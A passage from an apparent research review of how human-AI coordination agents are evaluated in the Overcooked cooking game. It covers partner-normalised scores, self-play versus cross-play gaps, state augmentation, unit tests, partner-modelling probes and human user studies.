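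To score an agent $\pi$ with these partners, they divide its result with each one by the result of that partner's own best response. For two players, Best-Response Proximity is

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{Aggr}_{i}\;\frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(\widehat{\mathrm{BR}}(\pi_i),\pi_i)},$$

where Aggr is a way of averaging over partners. They use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

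Best-Response Proximity extends the 2019 gold standard to every test partner. Suppose the best possible result is 4 soups with a clumsy partner and 15 with an expert. Delivering 2 fewer soups lowers a plain average by the same amount with either partner. Under Best-Response Proximity, the same shortfall is a loss of 50% with the clumsy partner and 13% with the expert. An agent therefore doesn't score badly merely because its partners were weak, and results with strong partners don't dominate the average.

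On this measure, the methods scored about the same in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts, where even self-play did well. The differences were larger in new kitchens where players had to pass items in both directions or share a narrow corridor, and larger still with several recipes. The methods also came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts. Enlarging the training pool helped less with experts, possibly because the pools contained too few different kinds of skilled player. A raw delivery count could easily hide the weaker results with experts, since a pair that includes an expert may serve more soups while falling further short of what it could achieve.

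Hidden-utility self-play came first in 13 of 27 comparisons across nine kitchens and three pool sizes, and maximum entropy training came first in 8. However, *ZSC-Eval* builds its test partners in much the same way as hidden-utility self-play builds its training partners, which gave that method an advantage. A similar advantage makes self-play agents a poor test of Fictitious Co-Play. Hidden-utility self-play also came first with people in Counter Circuit, which suggests that the overlap does not fully explain its results.

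Best-Response Proximity still doesn't measure how much each agent contributed. A test partner may avoid picking up onions, filling pots and collecting soups. Where cooperation is optional, the best response to such a partner is to do nearly everything alone, so an agent that ignores its partner can score close to 1. The ratio also depends on how well the reference agent learned. If that agent was poorly trained, the denominator is too small and a mediocre agent gets a high score. Because the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of the results, an agent can also fail completely with a fifth of its partners and still score high.

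### Reward as the main result in 2026

Recent papers still report reward as their main result. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares agents' average returns when paired with human proxies on the five original layouts, though it also tests agents on new ones. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports self-play and cross-play scores for a method that penalises training partners for approaching chosen game states. For example, a partner that has to avoid a certain spot must find another route to the pot. The main agent then trains in the ordinary kitchen with these partners and with copies of itself.

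The table gives the average scores, in points, for four of the seven methods they compared. The first number in each cell is for self-play and the second is for cross-play.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
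| Maximum entropy | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking has the highest cross-play score on every layout. But cross-play here pairs agents trained separately by the same method, so each method has its own test partners. In Coordination Ring, a pair of state-blocking agents scored 316 points and a pair of Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 166. If a method produces faster cooks, both players in its test are faster. Kang and colleagues also paired their agents with partners from other methods and found that state blocking still came first, which is better evidence that the agent itself is a good partner.

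A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mean that an agent plays equally badly with every partner, so the gap can't replace the scores themselves. In Forced Coordination, pairs trained with maximum entropy have almost no gap, but they serve only about two soups whether or not they trained together. Pairs trained with state blocking have a gap of 33 points but serve about eight soups in cross-play.

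The results for Forced Coordination also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that self-play agents did well there. In Kang and colleagues' test, they fell from ten soups to half a soup. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues paired them with other self-play agents, each with its own rigid way of passing things across the counter. The difference may also arise because Wang and colleagues stopped agents from repeatedly walking into counters or making interactions that do nothing, which leaves fewer ways to get stuck. *OvercookedV2* concludes that the original kitchens are not a meaningful test of zero-shot coordination, since low cross-play scores may come from unfamiliar situations instead of conflicting habits.

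A high average score with many partners doesn't prove that an agent adapts to them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent trained with a whole pool of partners may settle on one way of playing that works tolerably with everyone. The researchers instead sort the training partners into groups that play well together and train a specialist agent for each group. During a game, their system predicts what the partner intends to do next and switches to the specialist whose group fits best. With new partners and a full view of the kitchen, the system matched or beat a single best-response agent on six of seven layouts.

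Ni and colleagues tested whether the switching mattered by removing the selection step, and the score fell. This drop is more direct evidence of useful adaptation than the score alone, because the specialists and the test partners stayed the same. The researchers also measured how often each method chose the same action as the agent that had originally trained with the partner. One rival method matched that agent's choices more often but had a lower average score, so a closer match does not guarantee more soups.

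Most of these test partners had learned to cook, but not to adapt to what a new teammate was doing. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with partners that had learned to adapt. In its kitchen, both players must contribute ingredients to the same recipe, one of three, without discussing which. Agents using five existing methods succeeded in about 95% of games with partners that had a fixed preference, but in only 35% to 56% with the adaptive partners.

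An adaptive partner waits to see which recipe the other player chooses. The existing agents had also learned to wait, because their training partners always made the first move, so both players could end up waiting for each other. When the researchers trained the same five methods with adaptive partners, success rose to between 68% and 92%. The new test partners came from the same kind of training, which probably helped. Still, the earlier 95% had depended on a partner that would choose a recipe without waiting for the agent.

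## Tests that control the situation

A new partner acts in ways an agent did not expect, and those actions lead to situations the agent has never seen, such as an onion on an unusual counter. Either can lower the score. Several groups of researchers have tried to separate the two effects by choosing the situations an agent meets and observing how it plays.

### Conflicting habits or unfamiliar situations

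*OvercookedV2* describes games its researchers played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, a person could make these agents fail by leaving plates on several counters. The agents still had every skill they needed to make another soup, but they stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. They failed because they had never seen a kitchen in that state, not because the players had to agree on anything.

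A low cross-play score can have at least three causes. An agent may have trained badly, it may play well only in situations it knows, or its habits may conflict with its partner's. *OvercookedV2* treats only conflicting habits as a true coordination problem, and uses a toy example, the Button Game, to show how easily trouble with unfamiliar situations can be mistaken for a coordination problem.

In the Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, and one of $2N$ light bulbs comes on. If Alice presses button $a$, the bulb is number

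$$2a+b,$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat, whichever button Alice presses. Both players get 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if Bob is wrong.

If Alice settles on button 3 while training with Bob, he sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and learns what those two mean. A new Alice who prefers button 0 lights bulb 0 or 1, which Bob has never seen, so he doesn't know what to guess. The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and the agents succeeded within their own pairs but failed with partners they hadn't trained with. They then trained an agent with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and it got perfect scores in every pairing. Alice and Bob never had to agree on a button, so the gap between self-play and cross-play came entirely from bulbs that Bob had not seen.

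The game shows that such a gap can exist without a coordination problem, but not which kind of gap Overcooked has. In Coordination Ring, the researchers' ordinary self-play agents averaged 214 points with copies of themselves and 96 with each other. Some pairs did as well as in self-play, and many delivered very little. Suppose five of the ten agents circled clockwise and five anticlockwise. Of the 45 possible pairs of different agents, 20 would circle the same way. If those 20 scored 214 and the other 25 scored nothing, the average would be 95, close to the actual 96. The even split is hypothetical, but it shows that conflicting habits could explain the whole gap. Unfamiliar situations could also explain it, if an agent that always circles clockwise freezes when another agent comes towards it.

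### Starting from other agents' games

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers trained ten more agents by a method they call state augmentation. Every pair of the ten first played games together, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with copies of itself, but each game began from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times, collecting new states each time, and kept total training the same as for ordinary self-play.

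The agents never trained with each other. An agent might begin a game from a position reached by two agents that had not trained together, but it then played with a copy of itself. It could learn to play from unfamiliar positions without learning how any other agent would respond.

The table gives the average scores in points. The last column gives the percentage by which the gap shrank, where there was a gap.

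| Layout | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play, cross-play | Gap | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259, 257 | 2 | 259, 255 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278, 278 | 0 | 277, 276 | 1 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 214, 96 | 118 | 269, 198 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199, 138 | 61 | 200, 193 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163, 59 | 104 | 184, 140 | 44 | 58% |

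Although the augmentation changed only where games began, it produced large gains in cross-play. The augmented agents served about five more soups per game in Coordination Ring, four more in Counter Circuit and nearly three more in Forced Coordination, and no pair failed completely any more.

The paper's introduction describes the gap as nearly closed on all layouts, which is true of Forced Coordination but hardly of Coordination Ring, where 71 points, or three and a half soups, remain. That figure is a little unfair to the method, however, because the augmented agents also became better at playing with themselves. Some found a faster routine in Coordination Ring and scored about 300. One can instead ask how much of the original loss the new agents made up in cross-play:

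$$\frac{\text{new cross-play}-\text{old cross-play}}{\text{old self-play}-\text{old cross-play}}.$$

This gives 86% in Coordination Ring, 90% in Forced Coordination and 78% in Counter Circuit. These percentages are too high, because some of the improvement is general skill that would have raised the score with any partner. For Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two measures range from about half of the loss to most of it. Forced Coordination is the clearest case, because the gap almost disappeared even though self-play scores hardly changed. So even where cooperation is required, ordinary agents that failed with strangers had mostly not learned to deal with objects and positions that their own copies never produced.

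### What the saved states carry with them

The saved states came from games between the same ten agents that the researchers later tested with each other. A state records where both players stand, which way they face, what they hold and what lies on the counters, so it reflects the agents' habits, such as where they leave onions. The augmented agents that did well in cross-play had therefore already practised from positions typical of their partners.

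A shared pool of states might also have made the agents more alike. If most of the saved states in Coordination Ring suited clockwise movement, all ten agents might have learned to go clockwise without training together. *OvercookedV2* argues that separate training prevents shared conventions, but it rules out only those that form through direct contact between agents. Collecting the states from one group of agents and testing with another would give a clearer result.

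This worry matters less in kitchens like Forced Coordination, where the shared counter is so short that any group of agents would soon cover the places where a stranger might leave an onion. The same training also left large gaps in most of the hidden-information kitchens that *OvercookedV2* introduced, so a shared pool does not guarantee that agents have compatible habits.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers train one agent on arbitrary layouts, which would force it to handle a much wider range of states. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a similar method, which trains a single policy across randomly generated kitchens without a population of partners. The paper concludes that varied kitchens improve cross-play more than varied partners do. Kang and colleagues later tested this method on the original layouts,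 and its cross-play scores were higher than those of ordinary self-play in all four kitchens for which they give detailed results. For example, it scored 175 points against self-play's 41 in Coordination Ring, and 81 against 10 in Forced Coordination. These agents had not practised from their test partners' positions, so the improvement provides some independent evidence that variety of situations matters in itself.

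It does not support the stronger claim about partners. In the same comparison, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains agents with a varied pool of partners, did better than training in varied kitchens in three of the four layouts, even though the agents in varied kitchens trained for 3 billion steps and the others for 30 million.

The kind of variety also matters. E3T, one of the methods Kang and colleagues tested, mixes random behaviour into the training partner, which should produce many unusual states. It raised the cross-play score from self-play's 10 points to 105 in Forced Coordination, but only from 32 to 38 in Counter Circuit. In a large kitchen, random steps probably rarely produce the situations that a competent stranger creates on purpose.

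The researchers' own method, state blocking, varies both the situations and the partners' behaviour. It left a gap of only 17 points in Coordination Ring, against 71 with state augmentation. The two groups' training set-ups differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the kitchen evidently does not make a 71-point gap unavoidable. In Counter Circuit, the researchers removed one kind of training partner at a time. The cross-play score fell from 168 points to 38 without the partners that avoided states, and to 69 without copies of the agent itself.

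The small gaps in the table also depend on the agents, not just the kitchens. Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored 253 points in Cramped Room, close to the 259 in *OvercookedV2*, but they lost 66 points in cross-play, while the *OvercookedV2* agents lost 2. If Cramped Room had too few good strategies for agents to disagree, both groups should have found almost no gap. Apparently, two sets of agents can play equally well with their own copies but differ greatly in how well they play with other partners.

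### Is the original kitchen a bad test?

From these results, *OvercookedV2* concludes that the original kitchens are a poor test of zero-shot coordination. It argues that most of the layouts have straightforward solutions with few alternative conventions, so a cross-play score mainly reflects how many situations an agent can handle. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds that the five layouts offer only onions and one fixed recipe, so an agent always knows what its partner is cooking, though it may not know where its partner will go.

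These kitchens allow few alternative conventions, but other cooking games can allow more. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a different version of Overcooked that includes chopping and treats whole tasks, such as "get tomato", as single actions. Many joint plans earn similar scores in that version, and coordination is sensitive to which conventions the players follow.

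Whether the conclusion is right also depends on what the benchmark is for. If the aim is to find out whether an agent will be useful to strangers, a low score is informative whatever its cause, because strangers will create unfamiliar situations. But it is misleading to treat a low score as evidence that the agent cannot work out a partner's intentions, or a higher score as evidence that it has learned to. State augmentation, for example, raised cross-play scores a great deal even though the agents had practised only with themselves.

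### Why Carroll and colleagues doubted this explanation

Carroll and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2019. Their best agent had trained with a cloned model of human play, which behaved more randomly than a self-play partner. The agent may have done well because the clone led it into a wider variety of states, rather than because the clone resembled a person.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it had not solved the problem. More importantly, their planning agents worked out what to do afresh in each state, so they did not depend on having seen that state before, yet the joint planner also did badly with the human proxy.

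The planning result is evidence that handling every state is not enough, but it covers only two layouts. The joint planner also left counters out when it chose its next task, to keep the calculation manageable, so it could not plan to put an onion down for later. Carroll and colleagues considered this unimportant on those two layouts, where people rarely used counters.

The planner's main problem was that it planned for an efficient partner and was paired with a slow one. This is different from meeting an unfamiliar state or having two equally good habits clash. More practice from unusual positions would not have corrected it, because the planner already had the best joint plan from every position but wrongly assumed its partner would follow it.

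The two findings are compatible because the agents had different kinds of partner. The augmented agents in *OvercookedV2* played only with agents that had learned by the same method and worked at a similar pace, while the planners played with a human proxy, a model that imitates a person. Too little variety in training situations may explain most of the performance that trained agents lose with each other, and wrong expectations about a partner may explain more of what they lose with people. The augmented agents' cross-play scores cannot settle this, since none of those games involved a human proxy. Carroll and colleagues also left the question open, acknowledging that reinforcement learning on a wide enough set of states might "recoup most of the lost performance".

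### Unit tests

In 2021 several of the same researchers tested agents more directly, using Overcooked tests modelled on the unit tests programmers write for software (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*). A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Each Overcooked test puts an agent into a chosen situation with a chosen partner and checks whether it does the obviously sensible thing within a time limit.

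The tests fall into three categories, according to what the agent has to cope with.

| Category | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | The partner already holds a dish, and a pot still needs an onion that the agent is best placed to fetch | Fetch the onion and put it in the pot |
| Unusual partner | The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent is in the way | Move aside |
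| Unusual partner, recognisable only from its past behaviour | The partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard | Take over and deliver the soup |

The researchers wrote several versions of each situation because small changes, such as the position of an object, could alter what a trained agent did. They ran each agent 50 times on the tests and scored it by its average success rate. They also measured ordinary reward with 20 partners, ten of them cloned models of people and ten of them planners with human-like limitations. The main experiments used four new layouts.

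No trained agent scored above 65%, although higher scores were possible. A planner tuned for maximum ability passed 86% of the unusual-state tests and 95% of the unusual-partner tests. It also passed 75% of the tests that were supposed to need memory, although it had essentially none. An agent can evidently pass many of these memory tests by doing whatever job needs doing, without working out that its partner has left.

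The comparison between the best cloned models and planners fitted to human play is the clearest example of how little reward may show. The table gives their averages over the four layouts.

| Agent | Unusual state | Unusual partner | Memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Fitted planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner handled nearly four times as many of the unusual states, but the difference in reward is less than a third of a soup. Judged by reward alone, the two would seem about equally good. Ordinary games presumably contain few such states, so failing in them lowers the average reward only slightly, though it could lower the reward a great deal in a game where one comes up.

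Knott and colleagues also tested an early method related to state augmentation, in which some agents trained in games that began from positions recorded in games between people. On average, this clearly raised the agents' success rates on the tests. However, their reward stayed level if they had trained with cloned models and fell if they had trained with planners, so the change looked useless or harmful by reward alone. Success rates did not always rise. On one layout, agents paired with a planner in training did worse on the unusual-partner tests when their training games had varied starts.

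Reward could also rise without better test results. Agents that trained with a mixture of cloned models and planners earned more reward than agents that trained with cloned models alone, but did about equally well on the tests. The extra reward came entirely from one of the four layouts, and the partners used to measure it were the same kind of mixture. The agents trained with the mixture may have been better suited to those partners without being more robust in general.

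Varied starts produced no gain in reward in 2021 but a large gain in cross-play in *OvercookedV2*. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, the 2021 agents had trained with models of people and may already have seen many unusual states, whereas ordinary self-play agents had seen very few. Second, the 2021 starting positions came from human games, while the later agents practised from positions that their own test partners had reached. The second difference is another reason to want a version of state augmentation whose pool includes no states from the test partners.

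The unit tests also have an important gap, because Knott and colleagues discarded situations without one clearly correct response. In the example with the onion, the partner already has a dish, so the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner's hands were empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner was about to do. Such cases call for coordination in the strict sense. A high test score would therefore be good evidence that an agent can handle odd situations, but weaker evidence that it can settle on a plan with someone else.

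### When agents come to model their partners

To adapt to its partner, an agent must recognise what that partner is like. If the partner's skill is not immediately visible, the agent has to remember what it has seen. One way to check whether memory helps in a given kitchen is to train agents with and without it and compare their scores.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, did this for 37 tasks, including the five original Overcooked layouts. (A Dec-POMDP is a formal model of a team whose members each have only part of the information.) Memory did not reliably improve the agents' performance in any of the five layouts. The agents could see the whole kitchen and played with the partners they had trained with, so they had little to gain from memory.

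They also looked for signs of influence between the players. One measure asks how much player $i$'s past, $\tau^i_{t-1}$, helps to predict player $j$'s next action, $A^j_t$, for someone who already knows $j$'s own past:

$$I(\tau^i_{t-1};A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if the extra knowledge does not help. The researchers averaged it over each game and compared the result with the same measure after shuffling the actions. By this test, one player's past influenced the other's actions in only two of the five layouts. In all five, the players' simultaneous actions were linked more closely than their current observations explained, which the researchers interpret as a sign of rigid conventions.

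Both results are weaker than the comparison of agents with and without memory. In these kitchens $j$ has watched nearly everything $i$ did, so $j$'s own past already contains most of $i$'s. An agent that responded carefully to its partner could therefore score close to zero on this measure of influence. The link between simultaneous actions has the opposite problem. Its true value is zero for two agents without memory, because they choose independently once their observations are fixed. A positive result must come from agents with memory, or from an estimate that does not fully account for what the agents saw.

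Memory becomes useful when partners differ in ways the agent cannot see immediately. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) created such differences in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* by giving each partner its own speed at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. One partner might act at every step when serving but only at every ninth step when handling onions. The main agent was recurrent, meaning that its network carried information from one step to the next. It earned reward only for soups, apart from small bonuses early in training, and nothing in its design required it to keep track of its partner.

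The researchers varied whether the agent had memory, whether it trained with one partner or many, and whether it could control its partner's job. To give it that control, they added an action that switched the partner between preparing and serving, which made knowing the partner's strengths directly useful.

To find out whether the agent had learned anything about its partner, the researchers recorded the internal state of its network during games. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the partner's speed from that state, and tested it on games not used in its training. At the start of a game, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers. Its accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner, and rose most for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs. Accuracy was lowest for agents that had trained with just as many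 partners but could not influence them, even lower than for agents trained with a single partner.

A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. The agent's behaviour is better evidence of that. Agents with memory and varied training served more soups with new partners than agents without either, and they more often gave a partner the job it was faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game with one that had the opposite strengths. The delivery rate recovered in all three layouts they tested as the agent moved the new partner to the other job, which a fixed routine would not have done.

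Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five agents for each layout and kept the one with the highest score, so these results show what such agents can learn, but perhaps not what they usually learn. The control over the partner's job is also artificial, because the usual Overcooked agent can influence its partner only through its own moves. The agents whose networks held the least information about their partners had the same limitation, so a high delivery count in an ordinary kitchen is not good evidence that an agent has formed a model of its partner.

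The same study included agents that could not see their partners. Their only inputs were their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability. Agents with memory and varied training averaged 9.43 soups a game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

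The researchers take this as evidence that even blind agents form a model of their partner. The very low score without memory is weak support, since a blind agent also needs memory to keep track of the pot. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, because both agents had memory. But three of the six test partners acted at random at least 90% of the time, and the average combines their results with those of the three competent partners. Much of the count could be the agent's own cooking. However the work was divided, an agent can serve more than nine soups a game without seeing its partner.

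The agent's own speed mattered too. The researchers had it act at a moderate pace because a faster agent had less reason to learn about its partner and settled on a routine that did not depend on who the partner was. A faster agent would probably deliver more soups, so increasing its speed may raise the delivery count while making the partner irrelevant.

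## Scores and preferences with human partners

Unlike a human proxy, a person can notice an agent's habits during a game and work around them. People can also describe what the agent was like to play with, so studies can collect their opinions as well as delivery counts. The agent with the most deliveries is not always the one people prefer.

### The 2019 user study

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played a 400-step game on each of the five layouts, always with the same type of agent. The agent was trained through self-play, through population-based training, or with a cloned model of human play.

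The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two on three layouts, and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found a significant effect of agent type ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$). The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if agent type made no difference. In follow-up tests, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and the population-based one ($p<0.01$).

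These figures probably make the results look more certain than they are. The 224 is the number of games, not people, and games played by the same person are not independent. The researchers also removed 41 games before the analysis. In some of them, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent is not quite statistically significant ($p=0.06$).

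The differences between agents were smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people learn how an agent behaves and find ways to make it perform well, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving point even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it. Such learning mostly helps agents with rigid habits, because people have less to work around when an agent was trained with a human model.

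The researchers present this as a guess, and at least two other things could have contributed. In simulation, the proxy resembled the cloned training partner, which favoured the agent trained with that partner. The agents also differed slightly between the two experiments, because the researchers later improved the training settings and reran only the simulations.

### When the person does the adapting

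The 2019 agents had no memory and did not learn during play, so each followed the same policy $\pi$ throughout. Let $h_0$ be how a person plays before getting to know the agent, and $h_1$ how the same person plays afterwards. The improvement in the expected score is

$$J(\pi,h_1)-J(\pi,h_0).$$

Since $\pi$ is the same in both terms, the whole improvement comes from the change in the person's play.

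Suppose a rigid agent and a person serve 4 soups when the person plays normally, and 8 once the person has learned to stay out of the agent's way. A more flexible agent serves 8 with the same person from the start. Both agents then have the same count. The rigid agent still does useful cooking, but it leaves all the adapting to the person, and the count does not measure the attention and patience this takes.

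### Preferences after one-minute games

Strouse and colleagues counted soups and also asked people about their partners. Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with a changing sequence of agents. After every two games, participants said on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They were paid $4.00 plus a bonus of $0.10 per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which implies about 67 soups per person, or 3.4 per game.

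Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with partners of varied skill, came first on both measures. The table gives the $p$-values for four of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Deliveries | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play over self-play | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Fictitious Co-Play over the jointly trained population | < 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Fictitious Co-Play over the agent trained with a cloned human | < 0.001 | 0.047 |
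| Agent trained with a cloned human over the jointly trained population | not significant | 0.003 |

Teams with the two agents in the last row did not differ significantly in deliveries, yet people clearly preferred the agent that had trained with a cloned human. Preference therefore cannot simply have followed the score, though this does not prove that the two agents scored equally well. Fictitious Co-Play had a very clear lead in deliveries over the agent trained with a cloned human, but only a narrow one in preference. The two columns are not directly comparable, since the researchers had a delivery count from every game but only one preference for every two games.

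Strouse and colleagues looked at how the players moved to help explain the ratings. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in about 35% of time steps, more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination. The researchers suggest that more movement may mean fewer collisions and therefore better coordination. It could also mean the agent was doing more of the cooking itself.

In layouts with two pots, the researchers also measured how evenly each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People averaged 0.14 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 0.11, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Even use is better evidence of compatibility, because an agent that uses only one pot may wait there while its partner fills the other. But two players can each use both pots equally and still keep arriving at the same one together, so the averages do not show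 that the agent responded to its partner.

In the participants' comments, one person, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked being able to hand them tomatoes and plates, and found it difficult when partners "did not work on the same goal together but acted independently". Another found it most efficient when a partner chose a role and stuck to it, leaving the other role free. This participant was happy to adapt to a partner that did not change, so a good rating does not necessarily mean that the agent adapted.

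### Choosing what the partner does

*Controllable Complementarity* reports two experiments that together show how closely people's preferences can follow the score and what else affects them. In both, the agent had trained with varying extra rewards for filling pots, plating soups and delivering them. This variety was meant to prepare the agent for different partners, and it also let people adjust its behaviour by changing the reward settings.

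In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent. The new agent's settings were hidden and neutral. Participants played 45-second rounds and chose between the two agents twice on each layout. The new agent scored significantly higher on four of the five layouts, all except Forced Coordination, and people preferred it on the same four.

In the second study, 116 people played with three versions of the new agent and earned a bonus for each dish. They could set the behaviour of one version, could see but not change the settings of another, and had no information about the third's settings. After each round they rated their partner on a 21-point scale.

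The researchers then estimated how the ratings depended on the version of the agent and on the score, allowing for differences in layout and settings. The table shows how many rating points each factor added. The first two columns are relative to the version with hidden settings. The last column is the effect of control divided by the effect of one more dish.

| Rating | Visible settings | Control over settings | One more dish | Control, in dishes |
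|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1.76 | 2.09 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| Effective | 0.39 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Enjoyable | 0.18 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.1 |

The score mattered to people, but at the same score, being able to control the partner raised its enjoyment rating about as much as delivering one extra dish did. Seeing the settings without controlling them made the partner more predictable but didn't significantly change how effective or enjoyable it seemed. People also gave higher ratings when they thought the agent had followed its settings. For effectiveness and enjoyment, this effect was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves.

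Before a final round on each layout, participants chose which version to play with, and most chose the one they could control. On three layouts, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. The researchers take this as some evidence that people give up points for a more predictable partner. Participants may also not have known which settings scored best, since there were nine combinations and they had by then chosen settings in only three rounds on that layout.

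People's preference for agents they can control is not evidence that those agents coordinate well. A person who tells an agent to fill the pots and leave the deliveries alone has already divided the work. The agent only has to do its part, and the person can plan around it.

### Agents that think in kitchen tasks

Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, split each agent into a "manager", which chooses the next task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a "worker", which makes the moves needed to do it. People also tend to divide up the cooking by task, so the researchers expected this design to make the agents easier for them to understand.

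They trained one version with a behavior-cloned model of a human and another with a Fictitious Co-Play population, and compared each with an ordinary agent trained with the same kind of partner. The first comparison had 47 participants and the second had 24. Each participant played an 80-second game with each agent on every layout, rated both agents and said which they preferred. Participants earned a base payment of $3.00 plus $0.04 per dish.

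In both comparisons, the two-part agent scored over 18% higher with people, and people preferred it, though less strongly than the gain in score might suggest. They preferred it 57.68% of the time ($p=0.007$) when the agents were trained with a cloned human, and 65.25% of the time when the agents were trained with a Fictitious Co-Play population. In both comparisons, they also rated it as more understandable, intelligent and cooperative.

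The agents trained with a cloned human generally scored lower than those trained with a Fictitious Co-Play population, but received better ratings on every question. Training with human data may make an agent more pleasant to play with, but this evidence is weak. A different group of participants rated each kind of agent, and each person may have been judging an agent against the only other one they had played with. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, participants played with both kinds and slightly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents.

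Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues converted earlier results to 400-step games. On that scale, Fictitious Co-Play scored 157 points with a human proxy and 119 with people. Their own agent also scored 157 with a proxy, but 165 with people. These results show that agents with the same proxy score can do very differently with people. The 46-point difference does not measure how much better one agent is, because the proxies, participants and game lengths differed.

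### Trust, workload and getting in the way

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent that keeps estimating which type of partner it has and adjusts its play accordingly. Each of the 119 participants played three four-minute games, one with this agent and one with each of two other agents, in a harder kitchen with two recipes and time limits on orders. The researchers slowed the agents to a human pace, so speed alone is less likely to explain a high score.

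Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents ($F(2,166)=5.76$, $p=0.003$). Participants also rated the adaptive agent higher for trust and fluency (how smoothly the team worked together), but only than one of the other two agents. This may be partly because there was less usable survey data. The researchers dropped answers from people who failed attention checks, and the reported degrees of freedom imply about 86 people in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

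The questionnaire also covered workload, including how hard people had to work to reach their level of performance. The answers could reveal extra effort spent compensating for a poor partner, which the score doesn't measure. Other questions covered whether the teammate had contributed equally and whether the participant "had to carry the weight". These address who did the work much more directly, although the answers are one player's impression.

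In the most recent of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played a 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent, trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, had the highest average score. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. Participants received a flat payment, so a bonus for each dish cannot explain why they liked it.

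Biswas and colleagues had 25 people play with agents in the kitchen where both players must work on the same one of three recipes. Agents that had trained with adaptive partners succeeded more often, and people found them more responsive. The teams played several games in each round, and the agents adapted as the round went on. Repeated games can reveal whether a team improves with practice, but a rising success rate alone doesn't show that the agent is adapting, because the person may be learning what the agent tends to do.

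Crediting the agent is even harder when the team includes more than one person. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran a study with 30 participants in which two people cooked with one agent. Their agent improved team performance, but two people can also coordinate with each other and make up for the agent's mistakes together.

### Why the count is still useful

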